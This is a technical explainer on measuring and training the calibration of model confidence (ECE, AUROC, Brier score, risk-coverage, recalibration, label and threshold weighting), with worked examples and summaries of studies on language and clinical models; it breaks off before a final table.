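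A tiny change in confidence can have an even larger effect on ECE and AUROC. Suppose reporter A changes its confidence to 0.601 for correct answers and 0.599 for incorrect ones. With ten bins, the boundary at 0.6 now separates the two groups, so ECE rises from 0 to 0.479. AUROC rises from 0.5 to 1, while the Brier score falls only from 0.240 to 0.239.

Small samples inflate ECE. A's ECE of 0 was partly luck. If each answer had a 60% chance of being correct, A's ECE would average 0.12 across sets of ten answers. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured the effect by drawing subsets from 771 questions about gender and occupations. The average ECE of an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was 0.263 for subsets of 50 questions and 0.240 for subsets of 500. The standard deviation fell from 0.038 to 0.008, partly because the subsets of 500 each contain most of the questions and so overlap heavily.

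*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) estimates how large an ECE a perfectly calibrated model could get by chance. The method keeps the model's stated confidences, draws each answer's correctness at random with the stated probability, computes ECE, and repeats this 300 times. Two of the four groups of answers in the tutorial had an ECE within the resulting range, so the data gave no good reason to call them miscalibrated.

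Using fewer bins reduces the noise but hides more of the error. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that, for a version of ECE that squares the gaps, the bias from sampling fades as long as the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of answers. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) recommends adding the bin width to ECE, which gives an upper bound on how far the confidences are from perfectly calibrated ones. With ten bins, this adds 0.1, which is more than many of the differences between training methods.

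Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, replace the bins with a moving average. At each confidence level t, they average the differences z − q over all answers, giving more weight to answers with confidence near t. They then add up the absolute values:

smooth ECE = ∫ |average of K(t, q) · (z − q)| dt,

where K is a bell curve of width σ. Their method chooses σ automatically. Nakkiran and colleagues fixed it at 0.05 in their study of sampled answers, to make the results comparable with ECE in bins of that width. At σ = 0.05, the reporter who says 0.601 and 0.599 has a smooth ECE of about 0.008 instead of 0.479. B's smooth ECE lies between 0.31 and 0.37 whatever the width. Like ordinary ECE, the measure contains no information about discrimination. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) finds that smooth ECE plots make it hard to choose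 between two recalibration methods for this reason.

Neither version of ECE gives extra weight to errors near certainty. Overconfidence of 0.05 counts the same at 0.55 as at 0.95, though at 0.95 it means twice as many mistakes as the confidence implies. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) proposes a measure that gives these errors more weight. It averages (1 − z)/(1 − q) over all N answers, where q is the model's confidence and z is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The average is about 1 if the confidences are calibrated and rises sharply when the model gets answers wrong at very high confidence. The paper proves that this average can be arbitrarily large while ECE stays below 1/N.

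### Ties in AUROC

When most confidences are equal, AUROC depends on the few that differ. Suppose a third reporter gives 1.0 to nine of the ten answers and 0.9 to one. If the answer given 0.9 is incorrect, the AUROC is 0.625, which is better than chance (0.5), but if it is correct, the AUROC is 0.417, which is worse than chance.

In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the models gave the maximum confidence to 87–97% of their answers. Their AUROCs, which ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, depended on the remaining 3–13%. An AUROC of 0.65 might mean that a model ranks all its answers moderately well, or that it gives lower confidence to a few errors and the same confidence to everything else. The number of distinct confidence values, or the share of answers at the most common value, helps distinguish these cases.

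### Accuracy and the choice of questions

Suppose B's ability and its use of numbers stay the same, but it faces ten answers of which nine are correct. Its ECE falls from 0.37 to 0.13 and its Brier score from 0.2905 to 0.0745. A constant reporter who says 0.9 scores 0.09 on these answers, so B now has the better Brier score, whereas at 60% accuracy it had the worse one.

AUROC is 1 in both cases. Prati and Johari show that it depends only on how confidence is distributed among correct answers and among incorrect ones, not on the proportion of each. In practice, a change in accuracy usually changes those distributions too. If training fixes a model's obvious mistakes, the subtle ones that remain are harder to rank below correct answers, so AUROC can fall even if the model is no worse at judging any particular answer.

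The mix of questions affects AUROC too, because a model can rank its answers fairly well just by recognizing hard questions. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, tested this with versions of the same model saved at different points in training. They selected questions that one version got right and another got wrong, where a fixed estimate of difficulty doesn't help. On Jeopardy questions, they estimated the confidence of Marin 8B, an open model, from the probability it assigned to its answer. This method had an AUROC of 0.886 on all questions and 0.760 on the selected ones. A confidence estimator trained on the tested versions had AUROCs of 0.890 and 0.825.

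*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), a study of African languages, reports accuracy alongside ECE and AUROC and compares languages on questions of similar difficulty. Experiments that compare training losses need similar care when the losses lead to different accuracies.

A model's confidence may refer to one particular answer, or to its chance of answering the question correctly if it tried again. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, show that the expected Brier scores for these two targets differ by the variance of correctness across repeated attempts. If a model gets a question right 40% of the time and reports 0.4, it scores 0 against its average accuracy but 0.24 on average against single answers, and the 0.24 is this variance rather than a calibration error.

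### Risk-coverage curves

To directly measure the benefit of discarding doubtful answers, a user can sort the answers from most to least confident and keep only the top ones. Coverage is the share of answers kept, risk is the error rate among them, and a risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average risk as the user keeps one answer, then two, and so on up to all of them, so a lower AURC is better.

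B's risk is zero up to 60% coverage, then rises to 40% at full coverage, giving an AURC of 0.113. A's confidences provide no ranking, so its expected risk is 40% at every coverage level and its AURC is 0.4. As Kim and Kang note, AURC is like AUROC in using only the ranking of the confidences. But AURC also depends directly on accuracy, so some studies report excess AURC, which subtracts the lowest AURC possible at the model's accuracy and is zero for B.

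*Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) illustrates the practical gains. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 92.7% of 524 questions correctly, and its confidence had an AUROC of 0.717. Dropping the least confident fifth of its answers raised accuracy to 96.6%, because that fifth contained about 63% of the errors. Keeping only the most confident half added just another 1.1 points.

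*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) finds that common software draws points on the curve within groups of answers that have the same confidence, even though no threshold can separate them. This makes results look too good when verbalised confidence takes few distinct values.

### The refitting test

If a new training loss raises ECE, the model may have lost information about which answers are correct, or its confidences may only have the wrong numerical values. Relabelling the confidences can distinguish these cases. A strictly increasing relabelling changes the confidence values without changing their order or creating ties, so it leaves AUROC unchanged.

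*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) defines calibration error, for any proper loss, as the amount by which the best possible relabelling of the confidences would lower the loss. The remaining loss is the refinement error, which for the Brier score equals uncertainty minus resolution. The best relabelling replaces each confidence with the accuracy of the answers that share it. This lowers B's Brier score from 0.2905 to 0 and leaves A's at 0.24.

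To compare two models, or one model before and after a change in training, the test has three steps:

1. Split each model's labelled answers into a fitting set and a test set.
2. On the fitting set, find the increasing relabelling that minimizes the Brier or logarithmic loss.
3. On the test set, compute ECE and the Brier score again with the relabelled confidences, and AUROC with the original ones.

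If a difference in ECE disappears after refitting, it was a removable distortion. If one model still has a lower AUROC, by more than sampling noise, that is a real disadvantage, because no increasing relabelling of the confidences can restore a lost ranking. This disadvantage applies only to the confidence signal under test. The forecasting study showed that a model's activations can rank answers better than the numbers it writes. A removable distortion can still cause harm if nobody removes it, or if the fitting set differs from the questions that users ask.

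The fitting set must be separate because a flexible relabelling can memorize noise. If every answer has a different confidence, the best relabelling on the fitting set gives 1 to each correct answer and 0 to each incorrect one, which doesn't show how well it would work on new answers. Murphy's decomposition has the same problem in this case, because reliability equals the whole Brier score and resolution equals uncertainty, regardless of the model's real ability.

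Temperature scaling is much less flexible. It multiplies the log-odds of every confidence, log(q/(1−q)), by a single positive number. This can't move a confidence across 0.5, so reporter B's incorrect answers, which all have confidence 0.85, stay above 0.5. The multiplier with the lowest Brier score changes B's confidence to about 0.72 on correct answers and 0.63 on incorrect ones, which improves the Brier score to 0.209 but raises ECE to 0.42. Platt scaling also adds a constant to the log-odds, so it can bring these values arbitrarily close to 1 and 0. Calibration error that remains after temperature scaling may therefore still be removable by another method.

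Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two answers, but it can create ties. Suppose that in the fitting set, 60% of the answers with confidence 0.7 are correct, but only 50% of those with confidence 0.8. Isotonic regression gives both groups the same new value. If the fitting set differs from the test set by chance, and answers at 0.8 are actually correct slightly more often, the relabelled confidences have a lower AUROC on the test set than the originals. The test therefore computes AUROC before relabelling.

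Isotonic regression also maps the highest confidences to exactly 1 if all the corresponding answers in the fitting set are correct. Martin-Maroto and colleagues applied it to classifiers on 15 data sets, none of them involving language models. Their ratio, which should be near 1, averaged 1.12 before recalibration, 0.90 after Platt scaling and more than 300,000 after isotonic regression. A few wrong answers given with near-certain confidence can make the ratio this large while barely changing ECE or the Brier score.

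### Composite scores

Researchers often have to pick one version of a model or confidence estimator, and some combine ECE and AUROC into a single score to do so. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, trained more than ten kinds of estimator to judge the answers of six open reasoning models. They chose the settings for each by maximizing

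α · AUROC + (1 − α) · (1 − ECE), with α = 0.6.

With this choice of α, a gain of 0.01 in AUROC offsets an increase of 0.015 in ECE. Reporter B scores higher than reporter A, 0.852 to 0.70. At α = 0.4, A scores higher, 0.80 to 0.778. The order changes at α ≈ 0.425, and the data don't determine whether α should be above or below that value.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues conclude that there is a persistent trade-off between discrimination and calibration. Their best estimator by AUROC, a text classifier called ETTIN, had an AUROC of 0.672 and an ECE of 0.160. A variant that also models the structure of the reasoning had an AUROC of 0.670 and an ECE of 0.148. This comparison is weak evidence of a trade-off, because the AUROCs differ by only 0.002, while each estimator's AUROC varied across the six reasoning models with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04. Verbalised confidence did badly on both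 measures, with an AUROC of 0.603 and an ECE of 0.279.

They adopted the composite because selecting on AUROC alone often produced very poor ECE. This is expected because AUROC ignores the scale of the confidences, and recalibration might have removed much of the error. A composite that uses ECE measured before recalibration can reject an estimator with better discrimination because of calibration error that a few minutes of recalibration would fix.

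Berta and colleagues propose selecting models by their loss after recalibration instead. In their experiments, calibration error and refinement error reached their minimums at different points in training, so the point with the lowest total loss minimized neither. Choosing the point with the lowest loss after temperature scaling, and then recalibrating, generally gave a lower final loss on image classification and on larger sets of tabular data. Results on small data sets were noisier. The method doesn't require α, but it does require choosing a loss, and refinement error can rank two models differently under the Brier and logarithmic losses.

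## Weighting by whether the answer was correct

A developer who worries about confident mistakes may want incorrect answers to count for more in the loss. Some developers have the same wish when correct answers greatly outnumber incorrect ones, because most of the training signal then comes from the correct ones. The usual remedy is a label weight, which multiplies the Brier loss by w1 if the answer was correct and by w0 if it wasn't:

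w1·z(1−q)² + w0·(1−z)q².

With w1 = 1 and w0 = 3, a correct answer at a confidence of 0.8 still has a loss of 0.04, but an incorrect one has a loss of 1.92 instead of 0.64.

### The best report under a label weight

If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected loss is w1·p(1−q)² + w0·(1−p)q². Its derivative with respect to q is zero when w0(1−p)q = w1·p(1−q), so the best report is

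q* = w1·p / (w1·p + w0·(1−p)).

The effect is easier to see in odds. Dividing q* by 1−q* gives

q*/(1−q*) = (w1/w0) · p/(1−p),

so the weights multiply the true odds by w1/w0. A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. With w1 = 1 and w0 = 3, the odds become 4 to 3, which is a confidence of 0.57. Reporting 0.57 has an expected loss of 0.343, and the honest report of 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.416. The loss is therefore proper only when the two weights are equal.

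Counting gives the same result. Among 100 answers with p = 0.8, 80 are correct and 20 are not. Tripling the weight on incorrect answers has the same effect on the loss as including each of them three times, which makes 80 correct answers out of 140, or 57%. The model therefore learns to report 57% confidence in answers that are correct 80% of the time.

The weighting does not distort confidence when p is 0 or 1, because then q* = p. Between these values, the largest gap between p and q* is (√r − 1)/(√r + 1), where r is the larger weight divided by the smaller. This gap is 0.27 for r = 3 and 0.52 for r = 10.

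Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) prove in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* that the same formula holds for every differentiable, strictly proper loss, including the logarithmic loss. Experiments that weight the logarithmic loss, which are more common, therefore also show what to expect from a weighted Brier loss. As *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) recounts, Gneiting and Ranjan had already shown in 2011 that a score is unsuitable for judging forecasts if its weight depends on the outcome.

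*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* describes rewards that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence and still have their optimum at q = p.

### Recovering the true probability

Anyone who knows the weights can undo their effect on a model that has reached the optimum. Solving the formula for p gives

p = w0·q / (w0·q + w1·(1−q)),

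which turns 0.57 back into 0.8.

Caplin and colleagues tested this correction on 112,120 chest X-rays, fewer than 2% of which were labelled as showing pneumonia. They trained neural networks with a weighted logarithmic loss, giving pneumonia cases 50%, 90% or 99% of the total weight, and averaged the scores of 80 networks for each image. The averaged scores were calibrated only at 50%, where the weights were equal. At 99%, the weights multiply the odds by 99, so an image with a 2% chance of pneumonia should get a score of 0.67. The measured scores were close to the predicted curve at all three settings, and the inverse formula brought them back to the observed pneumonia rates.

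Charles Elkan in 2001 and Marco Saerens and colleagues in 2002 had already published equivalent formulas for adjusting a classifier's probabilities when one class is more common in training than in use. In 2015 Andrea Dal Pozzolo and colleagues derived another for data sets with part of the common class discarded. Caplin and colleagues show that Dal Pozzolo's formula matches their own once the discarded share is converted into a weight, although weighting and discarding may still lead a model to learn different things.

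The inverse formula assumes that training has reached the weighted optimum. If p is 0.8 and w0/w1 is 3, but training stops when the confidence has only fallen to 0.75, the formula gives 0.9, which is further from p than the uncorrected 0.75. A relabelling fitted to labelled answers, as in the refitting test, doesn't need this assumption. Platt scaling is well suited to this because it can subtract the constant, log(w1/w0), that a label weight adds to the log-odds, which temperature scaling can't do.

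### Effects on ECE and AUROC

Because q* rises with p, a label weight never reverses the order of two answers. A model that reaches the weighted optimum has the same AUROC as one that reports p, but its ECE is worse. Suppose half of a model's answers have a 90% chance of being correct and the other half have a 50% chance:

| w0/w1 | Confidence in the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
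| 1 | 0.90 and 0.50 | 0 | 0.170 | 0.738 |
| 3 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.200 | 0.213 | 0.738 |
| 10 | 0.47 and 0.09 | 0.418 | 0.345 | 0.738 |

All the added error can be removed, and it does no harm if a developer needs only a ranking. In *TCP_α*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a squared-error loss to train a confidence estimator for a classifier of Indian classical music. Because the classifier made few mistakes, they compared several ways of handling the imbalance between correct and incorrect predictions. They judged the results by discrimination alone because they wanted to find errors rather than estimate probabilities. Rejecting the least confident 8% of predictions raised the classifier's average F1 score, a measure of accuracy across classes, from 0.89 to 0.98.

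Developers who want calibration as well as discrimination also use label weights. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026), on models that answer questions about images, trains five confidence estimators with a weighted logarithmic loss. The weight on correct answers is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of correct ones, so the two groups have equal total weight. At the optimum, an estimator that can't tell the groups apart would report 0.5, whatever the model's accuracy. The study then selects among training checkpoints with a composite of AUROC and ECE, like the one Khanmohammadi and colleagues used. The ECE term favours checkpoints where the weight has harmed calibration less.

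The AUROC guarantee applies only at the optimum. The weighted expected loss can be written as

(w1·p + w0·(1−p)) · (q − q*)² + a term that doesn't depend on q.

When w0 is larger than w1, the first factor is larger for answers that are probably wrong. A model that can't fit every answer will therefore fit those answers more closely, which could raise or lower its AUROC. Foster Provost asked in 2000 whether weighting changes what a model learns as well as what it reports, and Caplin and colleagues treat the question as still open.

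### Rounding

AUROC can also change at the optimum if the model writes its confidence on a coarse scale. The expression above shows that the best available number is the one nearest to q*. Suppose the model writes tenths and w0/w1 is 10:

| True probability | Written without weights | q* | Written with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.0 |
| 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.041 | 0.0 |
| 0.97 | 1.0 | 0.764 | 0.8 |
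| 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.908 | 0.9 |

The weights give different values to answers with p = 0.97 and p = 0.99, which formerly shared the value 1.0. They also give the same value to answers with p = 0.1 and p = 0.3, which formerly had different values. The effect on AUROC depends on how common each group is. If answers are split evenly between p = 0.97 and p = 0.99, AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.628. If they are split evenly between p = 0.1 and p = 0.3, it falls from 0.656 to 0.5. If all four groups are equally common, it falls from 0.929 to 0.906.

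A weight on incorrect answers could therefore improve the ranking of a very accurate model that states its confidence only in tenths, by spreading its confidence values over more of the scale. Using whole percentages would work better, because all four groups would then have different values with or without the weights.

### Weights that depend on the question

A developer might instead give more weight to some questions, such as medical ones. If every answer to a question has weight v, whether correct or not, the expected loss is v·[p(1−p) + (q−p)²]. This is lowest at q = p for any positive v, so the weight changes how much the question influences training but not the best confidence to report.

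This result assumes the model can tell differently weighted questions apart. Suppose it can't distinguish an easy question, with p = 0.9 and weight 1, from an equally common hard one, with p = 0.5 and weight 3. It must give both the same confidence, and the weighted loss is lowest at the weighted average, 0.6, even though 70% of the answers are correct. Weighting questions by difficulty can therefore bring back part of the distortion that a label weight causes, because hard questions have more incorrect answers. The weights cause no distortion if they are unrelated to correctness among answers that look alike to the model.

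Multiplying the loss by a weight that depends on the model's reported confidence q is riskier. If the weight were q itself, the model could reduce its loss to zero by always reporting 0. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* proves that this kind of problem can occur when the weight depends on where a prediction ranks among all predictions. To keep the loss proper, a weight on confidence levels has to be applied in some way other than multiplying the loss by it.

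### CURE

Liu and Wang tried a label weight while developing CURE, their method for giving each claim in a long text its own confidence. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write claims in the required format, and to keep them relevant and checkable. They then tried to improve factual accuracy and confidence together with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those scoring above the group's average. Each claim contributed

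z + 1 − (z − q)² − ε

to its response's reward, where ε is a fixed cost that discourages padding. An automated checker supplied z by comparing the claim with retrieved evidence.

The model became severely overconfident, with about 95% of its confidence scores above 0.9. Liu and Wang give two reasons. The first is that correct claims increasingly outnumbered incorrect ones as the model improved, which biased the confidence term toward high values. The second is that GRPO scores whole responses, which differ mostly in how many of their claims are correct.

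The second reason is more convincing. A skewed set of labels doesn't bias the ordinary Brier score. If 84% of claims are correct and the model can't tell which, its best report is 0.84, which is below 0.9. But reporting 0.95 lowers the average reward by only 0.012 per claim, while the reward for a claim at that confidence is 1.90 higher if the claim is correct than if it isn't. The small loss from overstating confidence is easily hidden by the variation between responses. In training, the confidence reward rose and fell with the factuality reward, as Liu and Wang's explanation predicts.

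To counter the imbalance, they replaced the Brier term with a weighted average, in which each claim's weight is

w = (1 − b) / (1 − bⁿ), with b = 0.999,

where n is the number of claims in the batch with the same label. For small n this is close to 1/n, so the two labels have almost equal total weight. For large n it levels off at 1 − b, which limits the correction. In a batch with 84 correct claims and 16 incorrect ones, w0/w1 is 5.1. With 840 and 160, it is 3.8.

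At these ratios, the best report for a claim with p = 0.84 is 0.51 or 0.58. The optimum also moves during training. If the weights were exactly 1/n, the best report for a claim with p = 0.8 would fall from 0.53 to 0.43 as improvement in the model's other claims raised the overall share of correct claims from 78% to 84%.

Liu and Wang compared the variants on FactBench, a set of prompts chosen because they tend to produce factual errors:

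| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.605 |
| Joint reward, 4 responses per prompt | 82.2% | 0.181 | 0.198 | 0.608 |
| Joint reward, 8 responses | 83.2% | 0.165 | 0.181 | 0.612 |
| Joint reward, 16 responses | 83.9% | 0.154 | 0.192 | 0.620 |
| Joint reward, 16 responses, weighted | 83.9% | 0.143 | 0.188 | 0.621 |
| Confidence reward only, 16 responses, weighted | 78.5% | 0.136 | 0.197 | 0.602 |
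| Preference training of confidence | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.214 | 0.648 |
| Preference training, then factuality | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.195 | 0.667 |

The weight lowered ECE from 0.154 to 0.143 and barely changed AUROC (0.620 to 0.621). ECE changed more when the number of responses increased from 4 to 8, so the weight's apparent effect may be partly noise. The run with only a confidence reward had an even lower ECE, but there is no unweighted version to compare it with, so the weight's contribution there is unknown.

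### Why ECE improved

In theory, the weight should have made calibration worse. With batches of up to 1,000 claims, a model that couldn't tell its correct claims from its incorrect ones would minimize the weighted loss by reporting the same confidence for every claim, at most about 0.58. Its ECE would then be at least 0.26. The measured ECE of 0.143 suggests that the model was far from that optimum.

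The likely explanation is that confidence started above the honest report, while the weighted optimum is below it. Suppose a claim has p = 0.84, the initial confidence is 0.97, and the weighted optimum is 0.58. The calibration gap starts at 0.13, shrinks to zero as confidence falls to 0.84, then grows again, passing its original size only when confidence drops below 0.71. A training run that stops anywhere between 0.97 and 0.71 therefore improves calibration, even though the weighted optimum is badly miscalibrated.

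The weight also makes confidence fall faster, because it triples the expected gradient while the model is very overconfident. With the average weight kept at 1, the expected gradient is 2(q − q*), which is 0.79 at this starting point, compared with 2(q − p), or 0.26, without weights. However, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that the gradient of a Brier reward nearly vanishes when the model almost always writes the same few numbers, so confidence may barely move in that case.

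A label weight can therefore crudely correct overconfidence, but the right weight depends on how overconfident the model is and when training stops. With more training, the same weight could make the model underconfident.

The weight did not improve discrimination. Liu and Wang raised AUROC with a different method. They sampled four responses to each prompt and took the one with the worst Brier score. A larger model then rewrote only the confidence statements in that response to agree better with the checker's verdicts, leaving the claims unchanged. Finally, they used Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model to favour one text over another, to teach the original model to prefer the rewritten version.

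This made the model better at separating correct claims from incorrect ones, raising AUROC from 0.605 to 0.648, but it didn't make the confidence values more accurate. ECE didn't improve, and the Brier score of 0.214 was the worst of all eight variants. A final round of GRPO rewarded only factual accuracy and left the confidence tokens out of the update. The resulting model had an ECE of 0.136, the same as the weighted run with only a confidence reward, and a much higher AUROC (0.667 against 0.602).

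The full method also worked on Qwen3-4B, where it raised AUROC on FactBench from 0.512 to 0.661. On biographies with Llama, its AUROC was 0.676, below the 0.691 from the untrained model's token probabilities, although the trained model's claims were far more accurate (65.9% against 45.7%). Liu and Wang also varied ε, but not b, and found the best balance between accuracy and completeness at ε = 0.6. At 1.0, the model left out too much.

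### Class weights in clinical models

The same mathematics applies to medical prediction, where the label is whether a patient has a condition and the rare label is usually the positive one. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) trained three models to predict 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from their records and chest X-rays. They then retrained each model using a weighted logarithmic loss that gave more weight to patients who had the condition. The table shows Brier scores and AUROC before and after weighting, averaged over the conditions.

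| Model | Brier, condition present | Brier, condition absent | Brier, all patients | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedFuse | 0.496 → 0.215 | 0.063 → 0.195 | 0.135 → 0.197 | 0.739 → 0.742 |
| DrFuse | 0.511 → 0.211 | 0.065 → 0.212 | 0.138 → 0.210 | 0.726 → 0.720 |
| MeTra | 0.525 → 0.235 | 0.063 → 0.203 | 0.142 → 0.209 | 0.707 → 0.699 |

Weighting more than halved the loss on patients with the condition, but total loss rose by about half because there are many more patients without it. AUROC hardly changed. This is close to what the formula predicts. If the weights balance the two groups exactly, a model with no information reports 0.5 for everyone and has a Brier score of 0.25 in both groups.

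Calibration worsened most for rare conditions, where balancing requires the largest weights. MedFuse's adaptive ECE, which is computed with equal numbers of patients in each bin, rose from 0.037 to 0.047 for a condition that about 45% of patients had, and from 0.017 to 0.334 for one that about 7% had.

Lechuga López and colleagues nonetheless describe the weighting as improving calibration for the rare class, because they also compute ECE separately for patients with and without each condition. By that measure, MedFuse's error on patients with the condition fell from 0.492 to 0.084. But the measure penalizes well-calibrated predictions. If every patient has a 10% risk and the model predicts 0.1 for each, it is perfectly calibrated. Yet by this measure its predictions are far too low for the tenth of patients who turn out to have the condition, even though nobody could have identified them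 in advance.

Weighting did help with one decision rule, in which the models referred their most uncertain cases, those with probabilities nearest 0.5, to a doctor. MedFuse's AUROC, averaged over different referral rates, rose from 0.705 to 0.764 with weighting. For a rare condition, the cases nearest 0.5 in an unweighted model are mostly those with the highest risk, so the rule removes many of the patients the model has correctly singled out. Weighting moves typical cases nearer to 0.5, which changes who gets referred. Changing the referral rule might have the same benefit without distorting the probabilities.

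### Evidence from varying the weight

No published experiment appears to train a language model at several label weights and report both ECE and AUROC. CURE tested one setting of b, and the X-ray study tested three weights but reported only calibration. Results from other classifiers suggest that the outcome would depend on how overconfident the model was initially.

*Too Sure to Be Safe* (2026) trained classifiers to find anomalies in computer logs. Their average confidence when wrong was 0.996. Weighting the rare class lowered it to 0.718 and improved ECE and the Brier score. As in CURE, the weighting reduced confidence that was much too high.

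*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) compared several corrections for class imbalance on five public data sets, using two methods that combine many decision trees. Class weights raised average ECE only from 0.052 to 0.058 and AUROC from 0.850 to 0.861. Liu concludes that calibration suffers mainly from changing the data, not from reweighting the loss. But the choice of models may explain much of this result. Half of them were random forests whose trees could grow until each final group of training examples had a single label. Class weights can't change the share of positives in such a group, because it is always 0 or 1.

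Liu also varied the amount of correction using SMOTE, a common method that adds synthetic examples of the rare class by interpolating between real ones. As the number of synthetic examples rose from none to full balance, ECE rose steadily from 0.082 to 0.089, and AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.864. Both changes are in the direction expected from the theory for label weights, but synthetic examples also change what the rare class looks like, so the inverse formula doesn't undo their effect. Platt scaling did improve calibration, lowering SMOTE's average ECE across both kinds of model from 0.061 to 0.021. AUROC fell from 0.867 to 0.848, partly because Liu had to set aside 30% of the training data to fit the Platt scaling.

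## Weighting by confidence level

Some errors in confidence matter more than others. If a program uses only answers with confidence above 0.9, it makes no difference whether the model reports 0.4 or 0.2. Reporting 0.95 for an answer with a 70% chance of being correct does matter, because the program will use that answer. A developer might therefore want errors around 0.9 to count for more. Since multiplying the loss by a function of the reported confidence q can reward misreporting, the developer has to weight the decisions that people make with the confidence instead.

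### From decisions to a loss

Suppose a user accepts an answer if its confidence is above a threshold c and discards it otherwise. Accepting an incorrect answer incurs a loss of c, and discarding a correct one incurs a loss of 1−c. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected loss is c(1−p) for accepting it and (1−c)p for discarding it. Accepting has the lower expected loss exactly when p is above c, so c is the right threshold for a user with these losses. At c = 0.9, the loss from accepting an incorrect answer is nine times the loss from discarding a correct one, the same ratio as in the nine-point deduction of Kalai and colleagues.

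Different users have different thresholds. Let w(c) be the weight on users with threshold c. Everyone with a threshold above q discards a correct answer given at confidence q, so its total cost is

∫ (1−c) w(c) dc, from c = q to 1.

Everyone with a threshold below q accepts an incorrect answer given at that confidence, which costs

∫ c·w(c) dc, from c = 0 to q.

With w(c) = 2 at every threshold, the two integrals are (1−q)² and q². The Brier score is therefore the total loss to users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The weight 1/(c(1−c)) gives the logarithmic score. This weight is 4 at a threshold of 0.5, 11 at 0.9 and 101 at 0.99, so the logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

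Emir Shuford and colleagues derived integrals of this kind in 1966, and in 1989 Mark Schervish interpreted them as collections of decisions. Zhu and colleagues explain that every proper loss that is zero for a perfect forecast can be written this way, with a nonnegative weight. The loss is strictly proper if and only if the weight is positive at almost every threshold. Choosing w therefore amounts to choosing a proper loss.

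### Which errors cost most

If the model reports q, its expected loss changes with q at the rate

−p(1−q)w(q) + (1−p)q·w(q) = (q−p)·w(q).

This is negative below p and positive above it, so the best report is p whatever the weight. Adding up the rate from p to q gives the excess loss, the amount by which reporting q is worse than reporting p:

∫ (c−p) w(c) dc, from c = p to q.

Only users with thresholds between p and q contribute to the excess loss, because everyone else makes the same decision whether the model reports p or q. Suppose an answer has probability p = 0.5 of being correct and the model reports q = 0.7. A user with a threshold of c = 0.6 accepts the answer, with an expected loss of 0.30, when discarding it would have had an expected loss of 0.20. The difference is 0.1, which is c − p.

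The weight determines which misreports are penalized most. With w(c) = c, high thresholds count for more than low ones. At p = 0.5, overstating confidence by 0.2 adds 0.0127 to the expected loss, and understating it by 0.2 adds 0.0073. Under the Brier score, both add 0.04. The sizes of the penalties aren't comparable between the two losses, since doubling w doubles every penalty, but the asymmetry doesn't depend on the scale of w.

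The best report stays at p under a threshold weight but not under a label weight. A model that reaches the optimum has the same ECE and AUROC under every strictly positive threshold weight w. This also holds when the model can't tell some of its answers apart, because its best report for those answers is the share of them that are correct, whatever w is.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* proves that when the model must choose from a fixed set of numbers, the best choice is always one of the two on either side of p, but not necessarily the nearer one. The model should switch from one number to the next when p passes the weighted average threshold between them. If it can write only 0.5 or 1.0, it should switch at 0.75 under the Brier score and at 0.78 with w(c) = c. On a scale of whole percentages, the difference is negligible.

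### Weights from clinical costs

Zhu and colleagues designed their weighted Brier score for medical risk models, where the harms of errors are at least roughly known. Their main example is men whose prostate cancer is monitored with regular biopsies. A man at low risk of high-grade cancer could skip one. If missing a high-grade cancer is seven times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy, the right threshold for a biopsy is a risk of 1/8. Patients differ, so Zhu and colleagues spread the weight around 1/8 with a Beta distribution, a family of curves defined between 0 and 1. Beta(2,8) and Beta(3,15) both peak at 1/8, and the second is narrower.

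In simulations, weighting distinguished models that had equal Brier scores. Two perfectly calibrated models had the same AUROC (0.831) and the same Brier score, but under Beta(2,5), which emphasizes low thresholds, their weighted losses were 0.096 and 0.073. The difference came entirely from discrimination, because one model separated patients better at low risks and the other at high risks. In another pair with equal Brier scores, both models exaggerated, one only when it predicted risks above 0.5 and the other only below. Under Beta(2,5), the weighted loss was 0.108 for the model with errors at high risks and 0.123 for the one with errors at low risks.

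AUROC also weights thresholds, but implicitly. David Hand showed in 2009 that, for a calibrated model, AUROC is a rescaled average of decision losses, with thresholds weighted by the distribution of the model's predictions. Comparing two models by AUROC can therefore mean evaluating each one for users with a different mix of thresholds.

Zhu and colleagues fitted one model to the real biopsy results and others to results with simulated errors. The table compares the first model with two fitted to data in which 15% of the results were wrong. One of these two also had an extra informative predictor. Lower scores are better, except for AUROC.

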